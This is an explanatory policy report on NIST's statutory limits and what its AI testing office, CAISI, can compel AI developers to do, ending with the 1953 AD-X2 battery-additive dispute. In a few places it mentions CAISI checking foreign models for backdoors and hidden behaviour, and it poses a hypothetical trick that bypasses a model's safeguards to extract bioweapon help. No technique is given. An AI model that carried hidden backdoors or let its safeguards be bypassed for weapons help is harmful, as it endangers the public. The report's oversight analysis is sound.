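# NIST's non-regulatory statute and what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can require of AI developers

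## NIST, CAISI and the powers a supervisor needs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement and standards agency, within the Department of Commerce. Congress created it in 1901, and it was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. It maintains the country's reference standards for length, mass and time, calibrates instruments for laboratories and factories, sells reference materials of known composition, and publishes technical guidelines on subjects ranging from fire safety to cybersecurity. In FedScoop's *Meet the physicists making NIST the epicenter of quantum advancement* (2026), Stephen Eckel, a NIST physicist who worked on a new standard for vacuum pressure, described the agency's role as giving the country "the measurement infrastructure it needs to support commerce and industry".

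Since 2023 NIST has also housed a small office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them to the public. The office has changed its name twice and has never been able to compel an AI company to do anything.

That is normal for NIST, as its role in regulating gasoline pumps shows. A driver who pays for ten gallons has no practical way to check that ten gallons went into the tank. The US gallon is defined as 231 cubic inches, and NIST keeps the reference measurements that let anyone make an accurate test can. It also publishes a handbook of tolerances for commercial scales and meters. In a routine check of five gallons, a pump may be off by about six cubic inches, or half of one per cent. But NIST does not inspect the pumps. The states write the handbook into their own law, and state and county inspectors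 use test cans to check pumps and can take a bad one out of service.

Lawyers and officials call NIST a non-regulatory agency because it studies, measures and advises but cannot issue or enforce rules that bind private parties. Congress has made a few exceptions, placing binding powers over fabrics, fasteners and collapsed buildings in or close to NIST. Those exceptions are some of the best evidence on whether Congress could do the same for AI.

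The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has regulatory powers that NIST lacks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, according to an August 2026 NIST announcement. He answers to the same cabinet secretary as the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. BIS can refuse a company a licence to ship a product abroad, and a company that ships it anyway risks fines or prosecution.

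### Three names for one office

The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. From the beginning, it relied on the cooperation of leading AI companies, which agreed to share details of their models with it though no law required them to.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In explaining the change, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. Much of the testing work stayed. According to a list of duties published at the time by the innovation-policy group SSTI, CAISI was to help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers,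 and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, mainly those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty would fit awkwardly with a regulator's role if the office were later given one.

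On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". As a result, by mid-October CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The name change gave the office no new powers. The order applies to non-statutory documents such as websites and reports. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that the order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. The order did start a 60-day process in which the president's science adviser was to draft a new legal definition of the technology, though only Congress can enact one. NIST's current description of the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards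 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The agreements and standards are still voluntary. Most writing about the office calls it CAISI, so this report uses that name for all three periods.

### Whether CAISI is still part of NIST

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 made it harder to tell where CAISI sits in the government. In October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed that report, described CAISI as a Commerce Department unit and did not mention NIST. In November an Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called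 CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department". Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

NIST's own publications, however, suggest that CAISI is part of NIST. A November 2026 item on its news page, about how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, begins "NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards". On 24 November the agency asked for public comment by 22 February on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), attributes the request to "NIST CAISSI", and the draft has a number in NIST's own series of special publications. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Raman, NIST's director,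 has also been CAISI's acting head since July. The Associated Press, which called CAISI an "independent division", referred to NIST as its "parent institute" a few paragraphs later.

At the end of November 2026, CAISI was probably still an office of NIST, with a formal reporting line to NIST's director and an informal one to the White House. This is uncertain because it rests on how NIST labels its own work, and NIST's page for the office cites no order or statute that fixes its legal position. One commerce secretary set up the office and another renamed it, both without an act of Congress, and a secretary could perhaps move it elsewhere in the department in much the same way.

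CAISI's place in the government affects its powers less than news coverage might suggest. As long as it is inside NIST, it can do what NIST's statute allows NIST to do. Moving its officials to the White House would not by itself give them a right to see a company's unreleased model. They would need a statute that grants that right, or a power that another agency already holds.

### The five supervisory powers

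A government body that supervises an industry uses some or all of five legal powers over its firms: to demand information, inspect or test, set binding rules, stop or recall a product, and penalise. Familiar American regulators use all of them.

Companies whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, even after a bad quarter. A company could decline a mere request for the same information, which matters mainly when the information is embarrassing.

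A written report still depends on the honesty and competence of whoever wrote it, which is why some regulators can also check for themselves. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a factory that makes medicines, examine the equipment and take samples. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can buy cars from dealers for its routine crash tests. CAISI can likewise test a model that is already on sale or free to download. But it cannot buy a model that the developer has not released, so a power to test unreleased models would have to include a right of access to them.

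When people talk about regulation, they usually mean setting binding rules. An Associated Press story on ABC News contrasted CAISI with NHTSA, whose researchers, it said, crash cars with dummies inside, analyse the results, share them with the public and prescribe national safety standards. A carmaker must meet those standards to sell a car in the United States, which is why every new car has airbags. CAISI's researchers do similar work on AI models, but they cannot set binding standards. They can publish methods and findings, which developers are free to ignore.

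Stopping a product is a more drastic step. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and American airlines did not carry passengers on it again until the end of 2020. The FAA had to find a reason to act against an aircraft already in service, whereas a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it persuades the FDA to approve it. If Congress applied one of these arrangements to AI, its choice would determine whether the supervisor had to justify blocking a model's release or the developer had to justify releasing it.

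A supervisor needs penalties to enforce its other four powers, because a duty with no penalty is not much different from a request. In 2014 General Motors agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, then the most the agency could impose, because it had been slow to report a defect in its ignition switches. The fine enforced a duty to give the agency information.

Congress can grant these powers separately. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can compel witnesses to testify and can examine wreckage, but it cannot ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides what to do about them. A general call to strengthen CAISI therefore leaves open which powers it should get. When the office got its second name, Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that lawmakers now had to give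 it "sufficient resources and authority" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). That authority could mean a right to demand documents or a right to block a release, which are very different powers. Every case that follows, from battery additives in the 1950s to export controls in 2026, is assessed by which of the five powers the government held, which agency held them, and whether that agency could use them.

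### An official, an unreleased model and a release date

Suppose a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, plans to release a new model in three weeks. An official at CAISI suspects that a simple trick will get past the model's safeguards and make it give practical help with a biological weapon. The official wants to see the model before its release, have the flaw fixed if it is there, and delay the release until the fix works.

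Getting access to the model may be easy. Several developers have signed voluntary agreements that let CAISI test models before release, and they frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). If this developer has not signed, or has signed but finds the timing inconvenient, the official can only ask again. Ordering the developer to hand over the model would require the first two powers, to demand information and to test.

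Suppose the developer cooperates and the flaw turns out to be real. NIST calls the changes that result from its agreements "voluntary product improvements". Many developers would presumably want to repair a flaw like this one, if only to protect their reputation. But a developer might think that the tests exaggerate the danger, or that a partial fix is good enough, and then the official has no standard to hold it to. Someone could insist on the repair only if they had the third power and had already used it to write down what a model must not do and how a tester can tell if it does.

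The delay is the hardest of the three to get by asking, because it costs the developer money and may let a competitor release first. It is also the most urgent, since a recall does little good once a developer has published a model's weights (the files of numbers that make the model run) and others have copied them. The official would need to be able to use the fourth power within days, and would need the fifth in case the developer released the model anyway.

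The companies' own promises do not fill these gaps. On the day of the renaming order, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls and outside audits. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, an independent auditor assesses whether a company's controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board. An auditor might well find the flaw in the example, but the accord gives the official at CAISI no evident right to read the report or act on it. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which leaves open who would enforce them.

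Congress wrote NIST's statute and can amend it, so in principle it could give NIST the power to order all three things. But the three steps conflict with each other. Developers now share their unreleased models with CAISI, sometimes with the safeguards off, knowing that CAISI cannot use what it finds to block a release. If it could, a developer might show it less or involve lawyers in the testing. Yet an office that depends on goodwill cannot compel a developer that refuses, and a refusal is most likely when a release is valuable and the test results are bad. Could NIST hold the power to give these orders and still do its present work well? Or should another body hold it, with NIST supplying the measurements, as it does for gasoline pump inspectors?

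## What NIST's statute authorises and what it omits

NIST's organic act, the statute that created it and lists its functions, dates from 3 March 1901, and Congress has amended it many times. Most of what NIST may do is now in section 272 of title 15 of the 2024 U.S. Code, *Establishment, functions, and activities*. Its thirteen functions and thirty-two activities range from keeping the national standards of measurement to part-time teaching at universities. None lets NIST give an order to a private company.

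### How the list grew

The 1901 act turned the small Office of Standard Weights and Measures into the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau would keep the national standards, compare other standards with them, calibrate measuring apparatus and determine physical constants. It would do this for governments, universities, companies and individuals that asked. A thermometer maker, for example, could pay the Bureau to check a thermometer but didn't have to.

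Section 277 of NIST's chapter of the code, headed "Regulations", mostly covers rules for customers of the agency's laboratories. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to make regulations about fees, how accurate a standard must be to pass the agency's checks, and other matters needed to carry out the chapter.

By 1950 the Bureau was doing a good deal that the 1901 list did not mention, including work on radio, radiation and weapons. Congress rewrote the list that July and gave the Commerce Department clear authority for nineteen kinds of activity. It also assigned the functions to the Secretary of Commerce instead of the Bureau. The Secretary still holds them, "acting through the Director" of NIST.

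In 1988, when many in Congress were worried about foreign competition, a large trade act changed the agency's name and purpose. Congress wrote in section 271 of the U.S. Code that the renamed agency should "enhance the competitiveness of American industry", "assist private sector initiatives" and advance research "through cooperative efforts". Congress also named public safety as one of several things that good measurement underpins. These purposes would give some support to an official who wanted to delay a product for safety reasons, but they would give more support to the company selling it.

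The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, moved NIST further from writing rules. It made NIST responsible for coordinating how federal agencies use private-sector standards, "emphasizing where possible the use of standards developed by private, consensus organizations". Congress also told federal agencies to use such standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Act also made NIST the coordinator of conformity assessment, the checks that show whether a product meets a standard. If this pattern held for AI, a private standards body would write the test for a dangerous model, another agency would make it compulsory, and NIST would give both technical help.

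Later amendments added cybersecurity in 2014, AI in 2021 and privacy in 2022, but they hardly changed what NIST may do about these subjects. Congress created the binding powers over fabrics, fasteners and collapsed buildings in separate statutes.

### The verbs, sorted by supervisory power

The table compares the five supervisory powers with the closest wording in the two provisions that matter most to CAISI. Section 278h–1, the U.S. Code's provision on standards for artificial intelligence, dates from January 2021.

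| Power | Nearest words in section 272 | Nearest words in section 278h–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | "compile, evaluate, publish, and otherwise disseminate" data | "facilitate the creation of voluntary data sharing arrangements" |
| Inspect or test | develop "methods for testing" equipment and systems; "test, calibrate, and certify" measuring apparatus | "establish testbeds" |
| Set binding rules | "cooperate" in establishing "voluntary consensus standards" | develop a "voluntary risk management framework" |
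| Stop or recall a product | "advise government and industry" on technical problems | offer guidance on "mitigating risks" |
| Penalise | nothing | nothing |

Of the activities NIST's statute authorises, testing most closely matches CAISI's model evaluations. Congress authorised NIST to develop methods for testing systems, and a language model is clearly a system, so CAISI can evaluate one. But permission to test a model does not include a right to obtain it. Federal drug law gives the FDA a right to enter factories, and separate sections prohibit owners from refusing inspectors and set the punishment for refusing. NIST's statute has no equivalent provisions for AI models.

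A lawyer arguing that section 272 grants more power would start with its opening, which lets the Secretary "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". The list of functions follows the word "including", so it need not be complete. The chapter's purposes also mention public safety. In *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Reserve rule on consumer credit because it was reasonably related to the purposes of the statute that authorised it. The lawyer could argue that a duty to submit dangerous models is reasonably related to the purposes of NIST's statute.

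The argument is weak, mainly because the two statutes have different purposes. The Federal Reserve was carrying out a law that Congress wrote to make lenders disclose their terms, whereas Congress wrote NIST's chapter to help companies. An order to hand over an unreleased model fits poorly with assisting "private sector initiatives". The catch-all at the end of the list of activities is also limited to "other activities similar to those specified". Courts have also become stricter. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Control over the release of frontier models would very likely count as such a power, and the catch-all is too general to authorise it clearly.

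### The AI provision of 2021

Section 278h–1 deals specifically with AI, but it places duties only on NIST. It requires the agency to advance standards and guidelines for AI and to support technical standards for trustworthy systems. Congress also gave NIST two years to develop a risk management framework, which it published in January 2023. Developers are not legally required to use the framework.

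The provision allows NIST to support research and voluntary standards on the safety and robustness of AI systems, adversarial attacks, auditing, documentation, and anything else its director considers critical to trustworthy AI. In 2022 Congress added testbeds for finding the conditions in which AI systems fail or become open to attack. Together these cover nearly everything CAISI does with a willing developer. The director's discretion to add subjects lets NIST take up a new kind of danger without going back to Congress, but it does not expand NIST's powers.

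Congress also specified that the framework may "not prescribe or otherwise require the use of specific information or communications technology products". This stops NIST from using the framework to favour particular products, such as one company's software or one brand of chip. It does not stop Congress, or another agency with its own rule-making power, from making some or all of the framework compulsory.

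### Whether any statute names CAISI

Congress has given some quite specific subjects their own sections in NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code, including a Fire Research Center, a fellowship programme and the detection of xylazine, a veterinary sedative found in street drugs. The list of sections does not include CAISI under any of its three names.

Congress's annual spending law, *Public Law 119–74* (2026), gave NIST about $1.25 billion for research and services, but its paragraphs on NIST do not mention CAISI. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, the explanatory statement that accompanied the law set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Because CAISI's figure is a maximum, the commerce secretary could spend less on the office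 and still comply with the statement's wording.

Explanatory statements usually do not legally bind an agency. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned the Indian Health Service's decision to close a long-running clinical programme for disabled Native American children. Congress had funded the programme from a lump sum and had never written it into a statute. The Supreme Court held that the agency could spend the lump sum on something else, whatever the committees had expected. Section 4 of the 2026 law gives its explanatory statement the same standing as an ordinary conference statement, so CAISI is probably in much the same position. In practice, though, agencies rarely ignore the committees that fund them.

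CAISI could also be authorised in the yearly defence act, which Congress has used for most of its AI legislation. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reviewed the AI provisions of the December 2025 act and did not mention CAISI, but did note that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center had gained a statutory basis the year before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, reported that CAISI's responsibilities were still not codified. A bill to codify them won a unanimous committee vote in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). So there is probably no statute in force that names CAISI.

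CAISI's duties come from the Secretary of Commerce instead. When NIST announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it said CAISI had renegotiated its older ones to reflect "directives from the secretary of commerce" and the president's AI plan. A later secretary can withdraw such directives. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Section 272 did not prevent this, because it provides only that NIST "may" publish its results.

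The statute might make it harder to move the office, though. Until 2007 the Secretary could carry out NIST's functions through NIST's director or, "if appropriate, through other officials". Congress removed the second option that year. If a secretary moved CAISI to another part of the department and put someone else in charge, the office could have trouble relying on section 272, and would then need a different legal basis even for its current voluntary work.

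### Why silence is enough to leave NIST without power

American agencies have only the powers that the law gives them. Nothing in NIST's chapter forbids the agency to regulate AI developers, but the absence of a prohibition does not give it the power to do so.

The usual citation for the rule that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered states to follow its new rules on how quickly telephone companies could write off equipment when the states set prices for local calls. Faster write-offs meant higher prices in the short run, and several states objected. The FCC argued, among other things, that the states' slower method would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because Congress had reserved local telephone service to them,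 and the FCC could not expand its own authority just because it thought the result would be good policy. Justice Brennan wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act ... unless and until Congress confers power upon it".

The rule requires a grant of power, and NIST has none. The lack of an express limit on AI, like the one the FCC had run into, does not change this. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, contains the same principle. Section 555 of title 5 bars an agency from making an investigative demand "except as authorized by law", and section 558 does the same for orders and sanctions.

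A president cannot give NIST the missing powers by executive order either, because an order can only direct how an agency uses the powers it has. An order can change what NIST works on, and NIST lists executive orders among the things that drive its AI work. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models, and it states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

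No statute requires NIST to remain non-regulatory. The term describes what Congress has so far chosen to put in the agency's organic act, and Congress could add regulatory powers at any time through an ordinary amendment. The same MeriTalk report describes a House bill from November 2026 that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for powerful models. The wording of NIST's current statute does not settle whether the agency would be a good place for such powers.

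### The 2014 clause on regulatory use

One part of the statute contains a prohibition that is easy to read too broadly. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 directed NIST to support, on an ongoing basis, voluntary standards that reduce "cyber risks to critical infrastructure", such as power grids and water supplies. For this work, NIST needs companies to be frank about their weaknesses. An electric utility might tell NIST that its control room runs on software nobody has updated for ten years. If a regulator could use that admission to fine the utility, other utilities would withhold similar information.

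Congress therefore added a no-regulatory-use clause, now in section 272(e)(2). No federal, state, tribal or local agency may use information that anyone gives NIST for this purpose to regulate what a company or other organisation does. A second sentence preserves existing duties to report, so if the utility already has to report outdated software to its regulator, it must still do so even if it tells NIST first.

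The clause bars a very broad range of bodies from using the information, including NIST, which is itself a federal agency. But it protects only information given to NIST for one of the thirty-two activities, the one on cyber risks to critical infrastructure. It almost certainly does not protect a developer that lets CAISI test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Tests of hacking ability are less clear. CAISI might use the results to write advice for hospitals and power companies, and the developer could then argue that it had supplied the model for that purpose. No court seems to have ruled on this.

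For most of what CAISI learns, then, developers have to rely on other protections. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. If a developer signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and a company, the law behind it adds a duty of confidentiality. These rules keep a model's secrets from competitors and newspapers, but they do much less to stop one part of the government from acting on what another part has found. NIST said in the same May announcement that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so officials outside CAISI may see the results anyway. A developer that wants a firm promise against regulatory use has to get it written into its agreement.

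The same subsection also bans rule-making in NIST's work on critical infrastructure. The director "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" specific solutions or particular products, or require companies to design technology in a particular manner. NIST already lacks the power to require these things. The ban would matter if Congress later gave NIST a general power to make rules for AI developers without saying how it fitted with the 2014 text. Lawyers would then argue over whether a rule about a model's hacking ability was a rule about cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Congress could prevent this with a sentence in the new law. It could also extend the protection to AI testing. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the bill to codify CAISI, has similar clauses.

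### Powers the Secretary could lend to NIST

The Secretary of Commerce has more power than NIST's director and could in principle delegate some of it to NIST. Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950, which has the force of law, transferred nearly all of the department's functions to the Secretary and allowed the Secretary to authorise any officer or agency of the department to perform them. Courts generally allow such delegation. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington explained that an official may normally delegate authority to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise.

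The Secretary of Commerce can delegate only powers that the Secretary holds. No statute lets the Secretary order a developer to submit a model for safety testing before its release in the United States, so the Secretary cannot delegate that power to CAISI.

The Secretary has some power to compel companies. For example, the department conducts an economic census every five years, and businesses that receive the form must answer it or risk a fine. The law gives this authority to the Secretary and expressly allows the Secretary to delegate it within the department, which is how the Census Bureau can use it. A secretary might be able to delegate part of it to NIST. CAISI could then, perhaps, send AI companies a compulsory questionnaire about their products and spending.

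Census law allows the Commerce Department to use the answers only for statistics, so CAISI could publish a total for the industry but could not act against a company whose answers alarmed it. That limit would apply to NIST as it does to the Census Bureau, because a delegated power keeps its original purpose. Relying on a delegated power is therefore a poor substitute for having Congress write a new one.

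Export controls are the more likely candidate, and the department used them against two Anthropic models in 2026, according to Transformer. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Secretary can require licences, demand records and impose penalties, and BIS exercises these powers day to day. If the Secretary delegated some of them to NIST's director, CAISI might be able to demand certain records. The demand would still have to concern exports, which under these rules can include showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States. CAISI would find it much harder to use these powers over a plan to release a model only to American customers.

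### When a developer refuses

The CAISI official in the earlier example has three weeks to test a suspected way to bypass a model's safeguards. Suppose the developer has signed no agreement and, after requests have failed, the official decides to order it to hand over the model.

A federal agency's order normally cites the law that authorises it, and NIST has no such law to cite, so a letter it sent to a developer as an "order" would still be a request. Section 272 would let NIST offer the developer a contract "on such terms as it may determine appropriate", but the developer would have to agree to those terms.

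The developer's lawyers see this and decline. The refusal breaks no law and carries no fine. An agreement might have made a difference, since a company can promise by contract to do what no statute requires, but much would depend on whether the company could withdraw from it.

The official now considers a subpoena. If the recipient ignores a subpoena, the agency usually has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court first checks that the inquiry is within the agency's authority. CAISI would fail that check, because Congress has given NIST the power to compel evidence about collapsed buildings but no similar power for AI. If the official issued a penalty notice instead, the developer could ask a court to set it aside as beyond NIST's authority, and would almost certainly win.

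The official then takes the matter to NIST's director, who has no more power over the developer than the official does. The Secretary could call the company's chief executive, which might work, since the company presumably wants good relations with the department that controls its exports. If the call fails, the Secretary can ask BIS whether the model falls under export controls. BIS would have to decide that under its own rules, and the controls might not stop a domestic release.

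The official could also use another part of NIST's statute, section 278i of the U.S. Code, which requires NIST's director to keep two congressional committees, Senate Commerce and House Science, "fully and currently informed" about all of the agency's activities. The director could tell them that a developer had refused to let CAISI test whether a model could help with biological weapons. A committee can issue a subpoena, which a company has to take seriously, but its members have to agree on a demand, vote on it and negotiate with the company's lawyers, and perhaps two of the three weeks have already gone.

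If nobody persuades the developer to delay, it releases the model as scheduled. CAISI can then buy an account like any other customer and try the trick itself.

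## The battery additive dispute of 1953 and NIST's working culture

If CAISI bought an account, found the flaw and published its finding, the developer might well complain to the Secretary of Commerce. Something similar happened in the early 1950s, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists tested AD-X2, a powder for reviving car batteries, and reported that it did nothing useful. The Bureau had no power over the seller, but its findings hurt his sales, and the Bureau's director nearly lost his job over the seller's complaints. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history, gives the fullest account.

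### The claims for AD-X2

As a lead-acid battery runs down, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates. Recharging normally turns them back into working material. But if the battery is left discharged for a long time, the crystals grow into a hard mass and the battery will hardly take a charge. Mechanics call such a battery "sulfated". Charging it slowly, perhaps several times, can restore it with nothing added except water.

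Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, sold AD-X2, a powder that he claimed in his brochure would return about 70 per cent of discarded sulfated batteries to service. He also directed customers to clean the battery's posts, top up the battery and charge it slowly. Joseph Martin (2025), a historian of science, reports that the Bureau's scientists thought these steps explained why so many customers were satisfied.

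The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. In 1931 it issued a circular that dismissed them as a class without naming brands. Its policy was to test a commercial product only when another government agency had a reason to ask, and not to endorse or condemn brands publicly. Ritchie complained that the circular condemned his product without a test. His complaint about procedure was reasonable, because the general verdict was hurting him and the policy stood in the way of a test he believed would clear him.

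### How the Bureau tested it

In March 1950 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, asked the Bureau to check six of Ritchie's claims. Chemists found that AD-X2 was about 47 per cent magnesium sulfate and 43 per cent sodium sulfate, with the rest mostly water. Those are the compounds in Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, which the Bureau already knew to be useless in batteries. The staff also ran electrical tests comparing treated cells with untreated controls and saw no benefit.

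Ritchie objected that the Bureau had used the wrong procedure. In May 1952 Allen Astin, the new director, agreed to a test based on a procedure Ritchie supplied. Astin knew the test was politically sensitive and supervised it himself, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). The staff put AD-X2 into a randomly chosen half of the batteries, and only Astin knew which half. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from ten batteries, five of them treated, and could not tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones.

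Astin had written to Ritchie beforehand that he would expect him to accept the result, but Ritchie did not. He had wanted the staff to replace some acid with water whenever the liquid in a battery became denser than a set limit. The powder itself made the liquid slightly denser, so his rule could have led the staff to dilute only the treated batteries, which would have spoiled the comparison. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit, with the same treatment for both groups. But nobody had put the agreement in writing, and Ritchie called the change "ruinous".

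The staff of the Senate's small business committee, who had taken Ritchie's side, then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. In December 1952 they issued a press release that presented the results as a vindication of AD-X2. The MIT scientists had measured some effects but had not judged whether the product was useful. The Bureau repeated their work and could confirm only one of eight effects: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging, but only in acid much weaker than that in a working car battery.

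Ritchie's supporters also wanted a field test, with batteries in ordinary use. The Bureau began a small one in July 1953, when its staff treated three of six cells in the laboratory's own power supply and put all six back into service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had, on average, 3.5 per cent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three cells are too few to prove that AD-X2 ruins batteries, and the result came long after the dispute was over.

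### Who gave the findings their force

The National Better Business Bureau, a private body set up by businesses to police advertising, was one of the first to use the results. In August 1950 it sent out 50,000 copies of a bulletin that named AD-X2. The National Bureau of Standards had departed from its usual policy by allowing the product to be named. The bulletin helped Ritchie at first, as *Newsweek* ran a favourable article and his sales rose sharply. In January 1951 the Bureau of Standards published a fuller circular on additives, which the Commerce Department publicised. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last.

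The Post Office could stop the mail of a business it judged fraudulent. It asked the Bureau for its own tests and held a hearing in October 1952, where Astin and seven Bureau scientists testified but Ritchie did not appear. On 24 February 1953 it began returning Ritchie's mail to senders, marked "Fraudulent". Of the five supervisory powers, none of which the Bureau held, stopping mail comes closest to stopping a product.

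Senator Homer Ferguson thought the arrangement still amounted to regulation, and he pressed Astin on it at a hearing. "We don't want to be a regulatory body; we are a fact finding organization," Astin told him. Astin was legally correct, but Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, was also right when he told the same committee that the Bureau could "make the introduction of a new product on the market very difficult".

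The Bureau had this influence only while others chose to act on its findings. The Postmaster General suspended the fraud order after three days, at Weeks's request, and cancelled it in August, citing a lack of proof that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. The FTC brought a case in March 1954 and held hearings in thirteen cities to collect testimony from users. Its examiner ruled for Ritchie in November 1955 because he thought satisfied customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The full commission dismissed the complaint the following May. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and in 1960 the FTC ordered him to stop making that claim.

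### Astin's removal and return

Weeks had taken office in January 1953 promising a better climate for business. According to Martin, Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He gave the matter to Craig Sheaffer, an assistant secretary who had run a pen company. On 4 March Sheaffer ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives, and on 24 March he told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Astin offered it because he thought a director could not do the job without the secretary's support. A week later Weeks told senators that the Bureau's scientists had not been objective enough, "because they discount entirely the play of the market place".

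The department also took control of what the Bureau published. It withdrew the 1951 circular and required its own approval for new publication projects. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (April 1953) carries a notice that only the Department of Commerce may release it to the public. The Bureau put the withdrawn copies in an attic, and nobody appears to have ever lifted the ban, according to NIST's history. The agency's present statute would not prevent a repeat, because it allows the agency to publish its results but does not require it to.

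Scientists were furious. On 3 April, Bureau employees arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 of the staff threatened to leave, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*. Some of them worked on guided missiles, so losing them would also have been a military problem. Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, but its president refused to arrange this unless Astin stayed for the time being. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to let him stay temporarily.

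The Senate committee held its main hearings in June. Astin explained that a fleet owner's experience meant little unless he had treated half of his batteries and compared them with the rest. Edward Thye, the chairman, kept asking how so many businessmen could be fools. The sceptical senators came to respect Astin, though he did not persuade them about AD-X2. Weeks reinstated Astin on 21 August, as the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists who review the agency for the secretary, had unanimously advised.

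The Academy's committee did not report until 30 October, more than two months later. According to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953), it called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and found the evidence adequate to support the Bureau's position that AD-X2 was "without merit". Martin attributes Astin's return to a political campaign by scientists, and the dates fit that explanation because the formal scientific verdict came too late to have saved him.

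An earlier case suggests that the trouble may have come partly from the Bureau's place in a department that serves business, and not only from Weeks. In 1946 the Bureau's director was sending out a letter that corrected magazine claims about Aquella, a waterproofing paint. People hoping to distribute the paint complained through the governor of Georgia, and Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce in a Democratic administration, withdrew the letter. In a June 1953 editorial that Martin quotes, the physicist Gaylord Harnwell argued that the Bureau should become an independent agency if being in Commerce exposed it to harmful commercial pressure.

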